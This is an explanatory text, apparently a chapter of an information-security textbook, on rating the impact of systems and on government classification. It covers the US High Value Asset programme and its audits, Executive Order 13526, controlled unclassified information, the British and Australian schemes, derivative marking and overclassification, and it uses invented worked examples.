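| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

Federal agencies apply the rule again across the bottom row to choose a minimum set of safeguards. Because one of the three ratings is high, the wholesaler's system would count as high-impact.

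The rule's main advantage is that unimportant information can't lower the rating of important information. If the wholesaler averaged the integrity column instead, the result would be moderate, and the allergen records would get weaker protection because they share a computer with the staff rota. An intruder in a system can often reach everything on it, so it makes sense to protect the system according to the most valuable information it holds. The rule is also hard to manipulate, because nobody can lower a rating by adding harmless files.

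On the other hand, the staff rota now gets the same expensive protection as the allergen records. The company can avoid this by moving the records to a separate system. That may well improve security, provided the same password doesn't let an intruder into both systems.

The final label also doesn't show why a system received it, so a reader can't tell from the label alone which remedy the system needs. The wholesaler's system is high-impact because errors could hurt someone, so it needs checks on who changes the records. A file of informants' names would get the same label because the names must stay secret. The three separate ratings should therefore stay next to the label.

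The rule also doesn't account for many small harms adding up to a large one. A rival would learn little from the price one restaurant pays for tomatoes, but the prices all 200 customers pay would reveal how the company does business. Someone has to spot such cases and raise the rating by hand.

Finally, a three-level scale doesn't rank the systems within its top level. An agency with 40 high-impact systems and enough specialists to examine only five needs another way to choose among them.

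### A stolen secret has no recovery time

The cost of an outage adds up hour by hour until the service comes back. The wholesaler can therefore reduce the harm after the failure by recovering faster, and it knows when the harm has mostly stopped.

None of these measures, including the RTO and RPO, works for a leak. If a rival copies the wholesaler's price list, there is no downtime to tolerate, and restoring a backup doesn't remove the rival's copy.

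The company can still estimate the harm from a leak, but it has to start from how many customers the rival might win over. Suppose each of its 200 customers brings in $4,000 of profit a year, and the agreed prices last a year. Losing five customers would cost the wholesaler $20,000, which is within the $30,000 limit its leaders set for one incident. Losing 15 would cost $60,000, and losing 40 would cost $160,000. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of customers lost, which the sales staff have to guess. After an outage they could check their estimate against the accounts, but after a leak they would see only that some customers had left, possibly for other reasons.

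It is easier to value a secret by what it cost to produce, but the resulting figure is probably too low. Quinn and colleagues point out that a company can calculate what it spent developing a new product, but that if the design is stolen, it may also lose future revenue, its reputation and its lead over competitors.

A leak stops doing harm when the secret is no longer useful to whoever has it. Sometimes the owner can make that happen, for example by changing a stolen password. The wholesaler's old prices lose most of their value at the next round of negotiations. Fingerprints, however, can't be changed. For confidentiality, it would be more useful to record how long a secret is likely to stay valuable and whether its owner can change it than to look for an equivalent of the RTO.

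The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, shows how long the consequences of a loss can last. Intruders copied the federal personnel department's background-check files on millions of people, including some of their fingerprints. By November 2018 the office had paid $361 million for credit monitoring, insurance and help with identity theft, according to *Audit of the EPA's Management of its High-Value Asset Program* (2026), a report by the internal auditor of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The office had to keep providing identity theft services until September 2026, 11 years after the breach. The $361 million covers only services for the victims and leaves out what the files were worth to the people who took them.

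### The US government's list of high value assets

In 2015, the year the breach became public, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started the High Value Asset initiative. Large agencies had to identify their most important information and systems, and DHS would examine these for weaknesses. The programme later expanded to smaller agencies.

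An earlier definition from the Office of Management and Budget covered assets whose misuse or loss could significantly harm national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health. An official who runs one database might find this definition hard to apply, because it requires judging how severe the harm to the country would be.

Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by enhancing the High Value Asset Program*, replaced it with three categories. Mick Mulvaney was then OMB's director, and officials usually call his memorandum M-19-03. An agency may list an asset if it falls into at least one of these categories:

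- *Informational value*: the government, or an adversary, would prize the information highly.
- *Mission essential*: the agency can't perform its primary essential functions in the expected time without the asset.
- *Federal civilian enterprise essential*: the asset serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government's systems secure and resilient.

The first category covers sensitivity, the second covers criticality, and the third covers shared security services, which an agency might overlook because they don't belong to any one mission. An asset needs to fit only one category, so a file that no agency depends on can still qualify because a foreign intelligence service would want it. Mulvaney left the choice mainly to the agencies, but OMB and DHS can add assets to an agency's list. Military and intelligence systems that count as national security systems come under separate rules.

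Putting an asset on the list creates work for the agency. In May 2018, DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 18-02, one of a series of compulsory orders to civilian agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the duties in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). Agencies had a week to name a contact person and 30 days to submit a list in order of priority, which they then had to update every quarter. If DHS selects an asset for assessment, the agency must take part and fix any major or critical weakness within 30 days. If it can't, it must submit a plan and then report every 30 days until it has fixed the weakness.

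In a risk and vulnerability assessment, testers look for ways into a system, for example by scanning the network or sending staff fake emails. In a security architecture review, they study how the system's design and connections protect its data. After Mulvaney's memorandum, DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sorted the assets into tiers. Tier 1 assets are critical to both their agency and the nation, and DHS must carry out both assessments on them every three years. Independent assessors do the same for Tier 2, while agencies assess their own Tier 3 assets.

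Mulvaney's memorandum also makes the findings harder to ignore. If an agency decides not to fix a weakness, its head must sign a letter to OMB and DHS that gives the reasons and accepts the risk. An official who would otherwise put off a repair year after year may hesitate to ask for that signature.

### What the auditors found

By October 2019, civilian agencies had reported 851 high value assets, of which 212 were in Tier 1. DHS's own rules required two assessments of each Tier 1 asset every three years, or about 142 a year. GAO found that DHS completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019, roughly half the required number. The programme's manager told GAO that the department didn't have the resources to do them all.

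The other 639 assets, three-quarters of the government's short list, had received a label but no assessment, because DHS hadn't yet written the guidance for assessing Tiers 2 and 3. The delay seems to have lasted, since an undated CISA page on the programme still lists the requirements for both tiers as pending.

DHS identified 196 major or critical weaknesses across 134 assessments, and agencies missed the 30-day deadline for 160 of them. In early October 2019, 75 were still open. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because an agency can't redesign a network in a month. GAO criticised DHS's performance target because it counted only repairs made within 30 days, although the directive also allowed agencies to submit a plan. The programme was finding real problems in important systems, and agencies were fixing many of them, but it was much less successful at assessing every system on the list.

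Individual agencies had trouble protecting even the assets they had listed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Security Weaknesses in the Department's Mission-Critical High Value IT Assets* (2023) found that the department didn't always identify and fix weaknesses in these assets effectively, and hadn't followed CISA's guidance on protecting them.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. ExecutiveGov reports that the urgency depends on whether the asset is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. None of these criteria measures how much the asset matters to the agency or its enemies. That is sensible for routine repairs, because an intruder may enter through an unimportant machine, but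 the order therefore doesn't replace a list of high value assets. It revoked two older directives on software flaws but did not revoke 18-02.

The EPA audit is the clearest evidence of how a list can be wrong from the start. The agency had 34 high value assets in 2017 but only three, out of 116 systems, in 2024. The auditors examined six systems that weren't on the list and concluded that three of them should have been, which would double the list. They had picked the six for the environmental information they held, so the result doesn't imply that half of the remaining systems belong on the list.

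Two of the omitted systems hold companies' confidential data on pesticides and other chemicals. Their owner agreed that they should have been listed, and said that foreign and domestic attackers would value the information, which also covers chemicals managed by the US military. The third tracks the clean-up of contaminated sites under the Superfund programme. Its managers had stopped reporting it after 2021, saying that it no longer supported mission-critical functions. The auditors replied that the value of its information qualified it for the list.

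The auditors' own test is open to question, though. They treated information as valuable partly because it served goals in the EPA's strategic plan, but presumably most of an agency's systems serve some goal in its plan. An agency that applied the test generously would still have a long list. Plans also change, and by 2025 the EPA was no longer using the one the auditors relied on. The case for the two chemical systems is stronger because it rests on trade secrets that the agency has to protect and that outsiders would want.

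The audit also found that in the 2022 fiscal year, system owners identified 12 high value assets, but the central security office reported only five. The office said that it checked the owners' answers in follow-up discussions. It may have had good reasons for removing the other seven assets, but it didn't record them, so the auditors couldn't reconstruct the decision. The two counts matched in 2023 and 2024. The system owners mostly relied on the wording of a DHS questionnaire, and the EPA gave them too little guidance on how to judge the value of information.

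In a separate 2024 audit of the EPA's security, reported by MeriTalk, the inspector general found no documented procedure for checking that the agency's full inventory of systems was complete and accurate. If a system is missing from the inventory, nobody will ask its owner to fill in the questionnaire.

The EPA accepted the findings. By the end of June 2026 it had adopted written procedures for the programme and re-evaluated the three systems. The inspector general had asked that the procedures require records supporting each final decision. Such a record takes a few minutes per system and would let a later reviewer see whether officials who removed an asset from the list had considered only whether the agency could manage without it, or also who else might want it.

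## Setting a government classification level

When an agency lists a high value asset for its informational value, it judges that someone else would value the information highly. Classification starts with a similar judgement about a single piece of information.

The US rules are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. No amendment or replacement seems to have appeared by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the order as the guidance that federal agencies follow. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) covers its members' work on excessive secrecy and mentions no new order. In September 2026, Lauren Harper still treated it as the governing order in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix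 Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. (Information about nuclear weapons comes under a separate law.)

### The four conditions

In original classification, an authorised official makes the first decision that a piece of information needs a given classification level. Under the order, the official can do this only if the information meets four conditions.

The first is that the official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing to as few other officials as the work requires. Someone with authority over Top Secret information can also classify at the lower levels, but someone with authority only at a lower level can't classify information as Top Secret. Officials who miss their annual training, which must cover how to avoid overclassifying, lose their authority until they take it. An engineer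 without authority who writes something that seems to need a level must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Few classification decisions are original. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million in which staff carried an existing level over to new material, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That is about 840 carried-over decisions for each original one, so a mistake in an original decision can be repeated many times. These figures are rough, and the government's oversight office has published none since, because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to be useful.

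The second condition is that the US government owns, controls or produced the information, or that someone else produced it for the government. Information that a private company develops for itself therefore normally falls outside the order.

Third, the information must belong to at least one of eight subject categories:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations
- information from foreign governments
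- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and codes
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- the weaknesses or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and similar things relating to national security
- weapons of mass destruction

The list is broad. The scientific and economic category alone could cover much of modern industry, although officials are not allowed to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

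The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. The official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, which here means national defence and foreign relations, including defence against transnational terrorism. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage. It isn't enough to say that disclosure would be bad, but it probably is enough to say that another government would learn the most the official's government is willing to pay for an airfield.

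The official must be able to describe the damage, but the order doesn't require the description to appear on the document. The document only has to state a reason for classification, which can be a reference to one of the eight categories. Someone reviewing it ten years later may therefore learn that it concerned military plans, but not what damage the classifier expected. The EPA's auditors had a similar problem when they tried to work out why officials had removed systems from a list.

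An official can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, as the food wholesaler's 200 price agreements would.

### Three levels and two rules for doubt

The expected damage determines the level:

| Level | Damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
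| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The order doesn't define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful officials can choose different levels based on the same facts. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even "damage to the national security" is too vague, and wants Congress to have a task force define it strictly. Harper also says the CIA fairly often overrules the State Department after the department has approved a document for release. These disputes are about release rather than initial classification, but they show that agencies can disagree about whether the same information would do harm.

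If there is significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, the official must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is only about the level, the official must choose the lower one. Under the high-water mark for federal computer systems, the higher level applies instead.

An official's own incentives probably favour a higher level. If an unclassified document causes harm, people will ask who left it unclassified, but hardly anyone will notice a document that is Secret when it should have been Confidential. To counter this, the order allows officials who knowingly or negligently classify too much to be reprimanded, suspended without pay or dismissed, just as people who leak can be. It also lets people who think a level is wrong challenge it without retribution and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, though this kind of challenge is open only to those with authorised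 access to the document.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protecting. These rules are hard to enforce when a document is embarrassing and also dangerous to release. A report on a failed missile test might embarrass the programme's managers and also show an enemy how to defeat the missile. The managers could classify it to avoid embarrassment but cite the danger, and an outsider would have difficulty proving their motive.

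Finally, the official sets a date or event on which the classification will end. A plan for a naval exercise might stay Secret until the ships return to port. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the standard period is ten years. The official can extend this to as much as 25 years if the information will stay sensitive. The identities of human intelligence sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer, but no information may stay classified indefinitely.

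An official who classifies information has to estimate how long it will be worth stealing, which most business impact analyses don't record. However, an official who doesn't want to make that estimate can accept the standard ten years.

### Need to know and compartments

A clearance doesn't entitle someone to read everything at its level. Under the order, a reader must have been found eligible for access, usually after a background check, must have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and must need the particular information for an authorised government task. The last requirement is called need to know. For example, a Navy engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read a Top Secret cable about trade talks unless the engineer's work requires it.

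The need-to-know rule limits the damage that one disloyal or careless person can do. But it relies on whoever holds the information to judge each request, and a colleague with the right badge who asks politely may well get an answer without needing it.

A compartment is stricter, limiting information to named people who need it, whatever their general clearance. Intelligence agencies call much of their most closely held material "sensitive compartmented information", and other departments run similar special access programs. Suppose 4,000 people at a research laboratory have Secret clearances and 35 of them work on a new radar. With a compartment, the laboratory keeps a list of the 35, and the other 3,965 can't read the radar files even if they believe they have a good reason to.

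Only a few senior officials can create special access programs, and they must keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum. Unless a law requires the program, they have to find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level aren't enough to protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each program every year.

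Compartments have a drawback that a higher level doesn't. The radar team may spend months on a problem that an engineer down the corridor solved last year, and neither will find out. Fewer people also know about each piece of work, so fewer can spot an error in it.

### Sensitive but unclassified

Governments have to keep a lot of information private that has nothing to do with defence or diplomacy. US federal law makes personal income tax records confidential, for example, but their release would hurt the taxpayer rather than national security. The US government calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as information that needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy but doesn't qualify as classified.

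An official classifies a document by predicting the damage its disclosure would cause, but designates one as CUI by finding the rule that requires its protection. The CUI decision is therefore easier to check, but a document whose disclosure would cause harm can fall outside the system if nobody has written a rule to cover it.

CUI has been getting more attention. The Information Security Oversight Office revised its guidance in September 2026, citing cyber threats, foreign intelligence collection and leaks among its reasons (*ISOO Notice 2026-07*, 2026). *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that forthcoming rules will require government contractors to follow NIST's security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. A company can therefore face demanding security rules even if it holds no classified information.

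The CUI label doesn't by itself allow an agency to refuse a request under public-access laws. That may change for military records. In July 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for broad new authority to withhold them, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Transparency advocates told CBS that this could make it much harder for the public to scrutinise the department. If Congress agrees, CUI will become more like a fourth level of secrecy, without the damage test that applies to the other three.

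### The British scheme

In 2014, the UK replaced a longer list of markings, which included Restricted and Confidential, with Official, Secret and Top Secret. Under the Government Security Classifications Policy, nearly everything that public servants produce is Official, from a meeting agenda to a patient's records. Staff can add the marking "Sensitive" to Official material that needs more careful handling, but this doesn't create a separate level.

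The British levels also depend on who might attack. Official information may do real harm if it leaks, but it doesn't face a heightened threat, so departments protect it roughly as a large, well-run company would protect its own. Secret is for very sensitive information that needs defending against determined and highly capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. Top Secret is for the most sensitive information and the most serious threats, where a compromise might cause widespread loss of life.

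Because so much information is at one level, staff make fewer fine distinctions and can use ordinary commercial computers for most of their work. But they learn very little about a document from the label "Official". They have to look for the "Sensitive" marking or read the contents to tell an agenda from a medical file. If someone forgets the marking, a spreadsheet that would be dangerous to leak can look like any other.

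### The Australian scheme

Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework joins the impact rating and the classification in one step. The person who creates the information looks up the likely harm from disclosure in a table of business impact levels, and each level corresponds to a marking:

| Business impact level | Expected harm from disclosure | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | None or insignificant | Official |
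| 2, low to medium | Limited damage | Official: Sensitive |
| 3, high | Damage | Protected |
| 4, extreme | Serious damage | Secret |
| 5, catastrophic | Exceptionally grave damage | Top Secret |

Only the top three levels are security classifications. The adjectives for harm are nearly the same as the American ones, but Australia counts harm to organisations and individuals as well as to the national interest. The full table explains the adjectives in separate rows for subjects such as personal safety, the economy, infrastructure and international relations. In the personal safety row, potentially life-threatening injury is level 3, the death of one person or a small group is level 4, and widespread loss of life is level 5.

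These rows can help two officials who disagree find out what they disagree about. For example, one may think that people would die, while the other thinks they would only fall ill. Discussing that is more useful than arguing over the word "serious". The creator must also choose the lowest reasonable marking.

One weakness of the table is that it puts deaths, diplomatic quarrels and damaged infrastructure on one scale, so the people who wrote it had to decide which very different harms to treat as equal. Another is that the final marking, like the American high-water mark, doesn't show which kind of harm led to it. A reader who sees "Secret" can't tell whether disclosure would endanger an informant or upset an ally.

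### One report under two schemes

Suppose government engineers inspect a waterworks that supplies a city of 300,000 people and a nearby naval base. Their four-page report explains how someone with a contractor's stolen password could change the chlorine dose and switch off the alarm. Hundreds of residents could fall ill and a few might die. The base has bottled water but would have to delay supplying its ships for about three days.

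In the United States, the engineers send the report to an official with classification authority. The government produced the report, so it meets the ownership condition, and it describes a weakness in infrastructure. The official then has to describe the damage to national security. The three-day delay is harm to national defence, though perhaps not serious harm. If the official has significant doubt about whether to classify the report as Confidential or Secret, they must choose Confidential.

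The residents' illness is harder to count as damage under the order because it doesn't in itself harm defence or foreign relations. The order includes defence against transnational terrorism, so an official who thinks terrorists would use the report could count the illness and might then justify classifying the report as Secret. Another official might consider that too speculative.

An Australian official with the same report about an Australian city would start with the rows of the table. Damage to significant infrastructure in one state points to level 3. The possible deaths point to level 4, and the more severe harm decides the marking, so the report would be Secret. But the official might argue that the report wouldn't directly cause deaths, since an attacker would still have to get the password and use it. That would put the risk to residents at level 3 and make the report Protected.

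Now suppose that the naval base has its own well:

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks supplies the base | Confidential, possibly Secret | Protected or Secret |
| Waterworks supplies only the city | Probably unclassified, but may be CUI | Protected or Secret |

The city's residents are in just as much danger as before. In Australia the answer stays the same because the table counts harm to them directly. In the US, the main argument for classifying the report no longer applies, and the doubt rule favours leaving it unclassified. The report could still get protection as CUI if a law or regulation covers it.

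The American approach reserves a powerful form of secrecy for a limited purpose and leaves other harms, including harm to the residents, to other laws. This makes it harder for officials to classify whatever they would prefer to keep quiet, but it also makes the level a poor guide to total harm. Leaking a list of protected witnesses in an ordinary drugs trial could get several people killed, yet the list might not qualify even as Confidential.

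### Damage without likelihood or cost

Under the American and Australian tests, the level depends on the damage that disclosure would do, not on how likely anyone is to steal the information or how much it would cost to protect. All three would matter in ordinary risk analysis.

Leaving likelihood out makes sense. A diplomat who writes a cable can judge what a foreign government would do with it, but probably has no idea whether that government has broken into the embassy's network. The likelihood also changes as the document moves. It is safer in a vault in Washington than in a briefcase in a hotel, and staff couldn't relabel it at every stop.

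The likelihood of theft also depends on how well a file is protected, which depends on its classification level. If officials lowered the level of a well-guarded file because nobody had managed to steal it, the file would lose its guards and someone might then steal it.

But ignoring likelihood and cost can waste a lot of money. Suppose two reports get the same level because a leak of either would do $10 million of damage. A foreign intelligence service is looking for the first, which has a 20% chance of being stolen under ordinary office security. Hardly anyone wants the second, which has a 0.1% chance. If stricter handling costs $50,000 per report and prevents nearly all theft, it avoids an expected loss of about $2 million for the first report but only about $10,000 for the second, a fifth of what the handling costs.

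US agencies estimated that in fiscal 2009 they spent about $4.8 billion on information security for classified material, mainly computer systems and administration, according to the Congressional Research Service. They estimated that they spent another $2.7 billion on background checks, training and the physical security of buildings. The official who sets a classification level doesn't pay for any of this, or bear the consequences when a colleague in another agency can't get the information in time. At a public event in November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about threats from countries such as China and Russia.

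Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes making agencies bear more of the cost of classification. Each agency would publish what it spends on classification and put an additional tenth of that amount into declassifying records. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much could also face financial penalties. The declassification charge would give agency heads a reason to limit unnecessary secrets, but it might also tempt them to spend less on protecting necessary ones, because that would reduce the charge too.

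The British definitions partly account for likelihood, because they include how capable the attackers are. This would help with the two reports, since there is a stronger case for marking the one that a foreign service wants as Secret. But staff then need to know something about the threat, and they may underrate an attacker they have never heard of.

American special access programs take account of the threat without changing the level. The classifier still judges only the damage, and senior officials who know more about the threat decide whether the information also needs a compartment. That division of work seems better, because each person judges what they are in a position to know. But a compartment can only add protection. Even if nobody wants the second report, it will still get the full protection its level requires until someone lowers the level or the classification expires.

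## Carrying a level over to copies and new documents

An official who classifies a fact may never see most of the documents that later contain it. Someone quotes it in a briefing, someone else summarises the briefing in an email, and each new document needs a label. Derivative classification means carrying an existing level over to this new material. Of the 49 million derivative decisions that agencies reported for fiscal 2017, about 73% were at Secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. (The office is part of the National Archives and checks how agencies classify.)

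### From the source to the new document

Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), people who carry a level over don't need the authority to classify. They must have training every two years and follow the original decision even if they disagree with it. They work either from the document they are quoting or from a classification guide, which lists topics and the level for each. An official authorized to classify at the highest level in a guide must approve the guide in writing.

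The writer of a new document then does the following:

1. Look up each piece of information in the guide or the source document.
2. Mark each portion, usually a paragraph, with its own level.
3. Give the whole document the highest level of any portion.
4. Copy over the date or event that ends the classification, choosing the latest if there are several.
5. Add a name or personal identifier and list the sources.

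Suppose a navy is developing an unmanned submarine called the Heron. This is an extract from its invented guide, which an official signed in June 2024:

| Line | Topic | Level | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builder, number ordered, delivery dates | Unclassified | – |
| 2 | Battery endurance | Confidential | 1 June 2034 |
| 3 | Date and place of a coming trial | Secret | The trial ends |
| 4 | Maximum depth | Secret | 1 June 2044 |
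| 5 | Noise at each speed | Top Secret | 1 June 2049 |

In March 2027 an engineer writes a memo with four short paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Guide line | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| The builder will deliver the third Heron in June. | 1 | Unclassified |
| The second Heron ran for 61 hours on one charge. | 2 | Confidential |
| It goes back to sea off the north coast on 9 May. | 3 | Secret |
| The support ship's crane needs a new cable. | None | Unclassified |

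The memo as a whole is labelled Secret until 1 June 2034. The guide doesn't mention cranes, and the engineer sees nothing sensitive about this one. If the engineer thought it was sensitive, they would have to refer the matter to an official with classification authority.

When the trial ends in May, the third paragraph stops being secret. The memo then contains nothing above Confidential, but its front page will probably be marked Secret for another seven years because nobody has a reason to change it. If a colleague then combines the memo with a report on the Heron's maximum depth, the new document will be Secret until 2044. Combining documents can raise the level and postpone the date, but it can't do the reverse.

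The engineer could have avoided some of this by putting the trial date on a separate sheet, which would have left the memo only Confidential. The order tells writers to use a classified addendum like this whenever practicable.

Marking each paragraph also helps people who reuse parts of the memo. A press officer can copy the delivery date from the first paragraph without asking anyone. If the memo had only a Secret label on its front page, the press officer would have to check the date's level in the guide or wrongly treat it as Secret, and that mistake could spread to every document that quoted the memo.

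A guide can also prolong secrecy by accident. Under the order, a document marked from a guide can normally stay classified for up to 25 years from its own date. If line 2 gave a ten-year period instead of a fixed date, each new memo about the battery could start a new ten-year period.

### Harmless facts that add up

A navy has eight minesweepers, and each shipyard publishes the repair dates of the ships it looks after. A planner who combines the eight notices in one table sees that only one minesweeper can sail in the second week of October. This information would help anyone hoping to block a harbour with mines.

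Under the compilation rule, an official can classify the table while each notice stays unclassified, provided the connection the table reveals meets the usual tests for classification. If one of the notices already showed that seven ships would be in dock together, the table would add nothing and the rule wouldn't apply. Quantity alone doesn't justify classification either. A thousand pages of canteen menus stay unclassified unless together they show something that a single menu doesn't, such as how many sailors are on the base.

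Derivative classifiers can easily miss these cases because their sources contain no warning. Every notice is unclassified, so anyone who follows the five steps mechanically will leave the table unclassified too. The navy can reduce the risk by adding a line to its guide for the number of minesweepers able to sail in a given week. But a foreign analyst can still collect the same eight notices and draw up the same table. To keep the October gap secret, the navy has to persuade the shipyards to publish less.

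### How a classification ends

Downgrading information lowers its classification level, and declassifying it removes the level. The official who originally classified the information can do either, as can that official's successor or supervisor. They are supposed to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the tests for classification. In exceptional cases, a senior official can release information that still meets those tests if the public interest outweighs the damage.

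If nobody acts earlier, the classification ends on the date or event in the label. Records of permanent historical value also lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt information in nine categories, such as the identities of human sources, information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and war plans still in force. Most exemptions end after 50 years, though agencies can ask for longer.

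In practice, agencies do review the records, and in fiscal 2017 they declassified 55% of the 83 million pages they reviewed under the 25-year rule. The Information Security Oversight Office called this rate unacceptably low. It thought reviewers were mostly applying their guidance correctly, but that the guidance was too cautious. Part of the problem is pass-fail review, in which one sensitive passage keeps a whole document classified.

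People can also ask an agency to review a particular document, and reviewers then often black out the sensitive passages and release the rest. In 2017, agencies released 51% of this material in full and 40% in part. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people don't request documents at random and "in part" could mean that very little was released. This kind of review is also slow, and more than 20,000 requests had been waiting for over a year.

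The Public Interest Declassification Board has been pressing for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and of 17 interview records. Both come from the commission that investigated the attacks, which wanted its records released as fully as possible. In September 2026, just before the 25th anniversary, the board was still trying to advance the review, according to a post on its blog, *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026). The 25-year limit runs from the date of a record rather than from the events in it, so anything the commission wrote in 2004 doesn't reach the limit until the end of 2029.

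A leak doesn't by itself declassify a document. The Congressional Research Service notes that WikiLeaks put more than 600,000 classified documents online. Anyone could read them, but a government employee who copied a paragraph from one into a new memo still had to mark it as classified.

Leaked information stays classified for two reasons. If leaks did declassify information, anyone who stole a document could cancel its protection by leaking it. An official who treats a leaked document as open may also confirm that it is genuine, which a foreign government might otherwise have doubted. The government can still deliberately declassify a leaked document if it decides that secrecy has become pointless, but it can't easily reverse that decision. To reclassify information after a proper release, the agency's head must find in writing that this is necessary to prevent significant damage, and the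 agency must have a reasonable chance of recovering the information without drawing attention to it.

### How often the labels are wrong

In fiscal 2024, inspectors visited five agencies and checked 161 classified documents. They found errors or discrepancies in 34%, or about 55 documents, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common fault was a missing list of sources. Other documents misstated how long they should stay classified, who had classified them or what they were based on.

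These faults make a label hard to trace, but a document can have any of them and still be at the right level, so the 34% isn't a rate of over-classification. The sample is also weak evidence about the agencies that produce the most secrets, because four of the five agencies in it mainly used other agencies' classified information. One of the five had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, and the inspectors found that most were email replies and forwards. If other agencies count in the same way, a good part of the 49 million may also be email replies and forwards.

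The guides are worse than the documents. The Information Security Oversight Office (2024) examined 38 guides from eight agencies and found that 70% lacked something the rules require. About a third didn't give a level for every item. An engineer using such a guide has to choose a level, which engineers aren't authorised to do. A year later, eight of the nine guides the office examined were deficient. One agency had a guide that followed the rules, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

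Congress tried to get more evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required agencies' inspectors general to assess whether their agencies were following the rules. Their reviews don't always test actual documents. The DoD Inspector General (2025) closed a recommendation to US Central Command after the command showed that its training gave clear guidance on marking portions. Such training is useful, but trained people still make mistakes, and checking a sample of recent documents would show how many.

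It is much harder to say how much information shouldn't be classified at all. In its 2017 report, the oversight office judged that most inaccurate classification is over-classification, but that the government needed better data to tell how common it is. Formal challenges give some indirect evidence. Staff challenged 721 classifications that year and got 58 (8%) overturned at least in part. People presumably challenge the labels that look most doubtful, so the rate for all labels could be lower. But most people who see a doubtful label probably don't challenge it, and the six largest intelligence agencies reported three challenges between them.

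The release of 55% of pages after 25 years doesn't show whether they were labeled correctly either, because a page can deserve its label when it was written and be harmless 25 years later.

The cost figures are no better. Agencies estimated that they spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, and government contractors spent about another $1.5 billion. In September 2018 the office's director stopped collecting these estimates along with the counts of decisions, as Bradley (2018) explained in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*. The office still asks about a few items, including background investigations for clearances:

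| Fiscal year | Reported cost of investigations |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $714 million |
| 2023 | $300 million |
| 2024 | $983 million |

The office thinks it is more likely that agencies keep changing how they count spending than that it actually fell by half two years in a row. By 2024, the office was calling the estimating process useless.

### Marking too much or too little

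The engineer with the Heron memo can mark all of it Secret in a second, but would need several minutes to check every paragraph against the guide. The engineer is also more likely to be blamed for marking too little than too much, as are the officials who set the first level. Agencies can have worse motives than haste or caution. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have exploited over-classification, which keeps the public and Congress from learning whether the government is acting lawfully.

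One proposed solution is better classification guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, merged all its guides into one. The entries explain why the information needs protection, what damage disclosure could do, and how to discuss the subject in unclassified terms. Writers can therefore see the reasoning even when officials leave it off the document itself, as the order allows. The agency has since put the guide on a searchable internal website.

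Inspectors could also check documents more often. In 2017, the agencies with fewer marking errors tended to use templates and marking software and to review samples of their own documents regularly. Well-run agencies may do all of these things, so the software may not be the reason they made fewer errors. Inspections also achieve little if nobody acts on them, and agencies had dealt with only 39% of the original findings by the time of follow-up visits.

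The Information Security Oversight Office has also urged the president to abolish the Confidential level. Agencies already run their computer networks, clearances and safes at two levels, so the third adds a distinction that staff can get wrong. But the Heron's battery endurance, now Confidential, would then have to become either Secret or unclassified, and a cautious official might well choose Secret. Abolishing the level would reduce over-classification only if much of what is now Confidential became unclassified.

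The main objection to all these fixes is that marking too little does more harm than marking too much. An agency can remove a needless label later, but it can't take back a secret that a foreign government has read. Suppose a needless Secret marking costs $50 in extra handling, while a missing one leads to $1 million of damage one time in a thousand, or $1,000 on average. The engineer should then mark any paragraph that has more than about a 5% chance of being secret, even though many of those markings would turn out to be needless.

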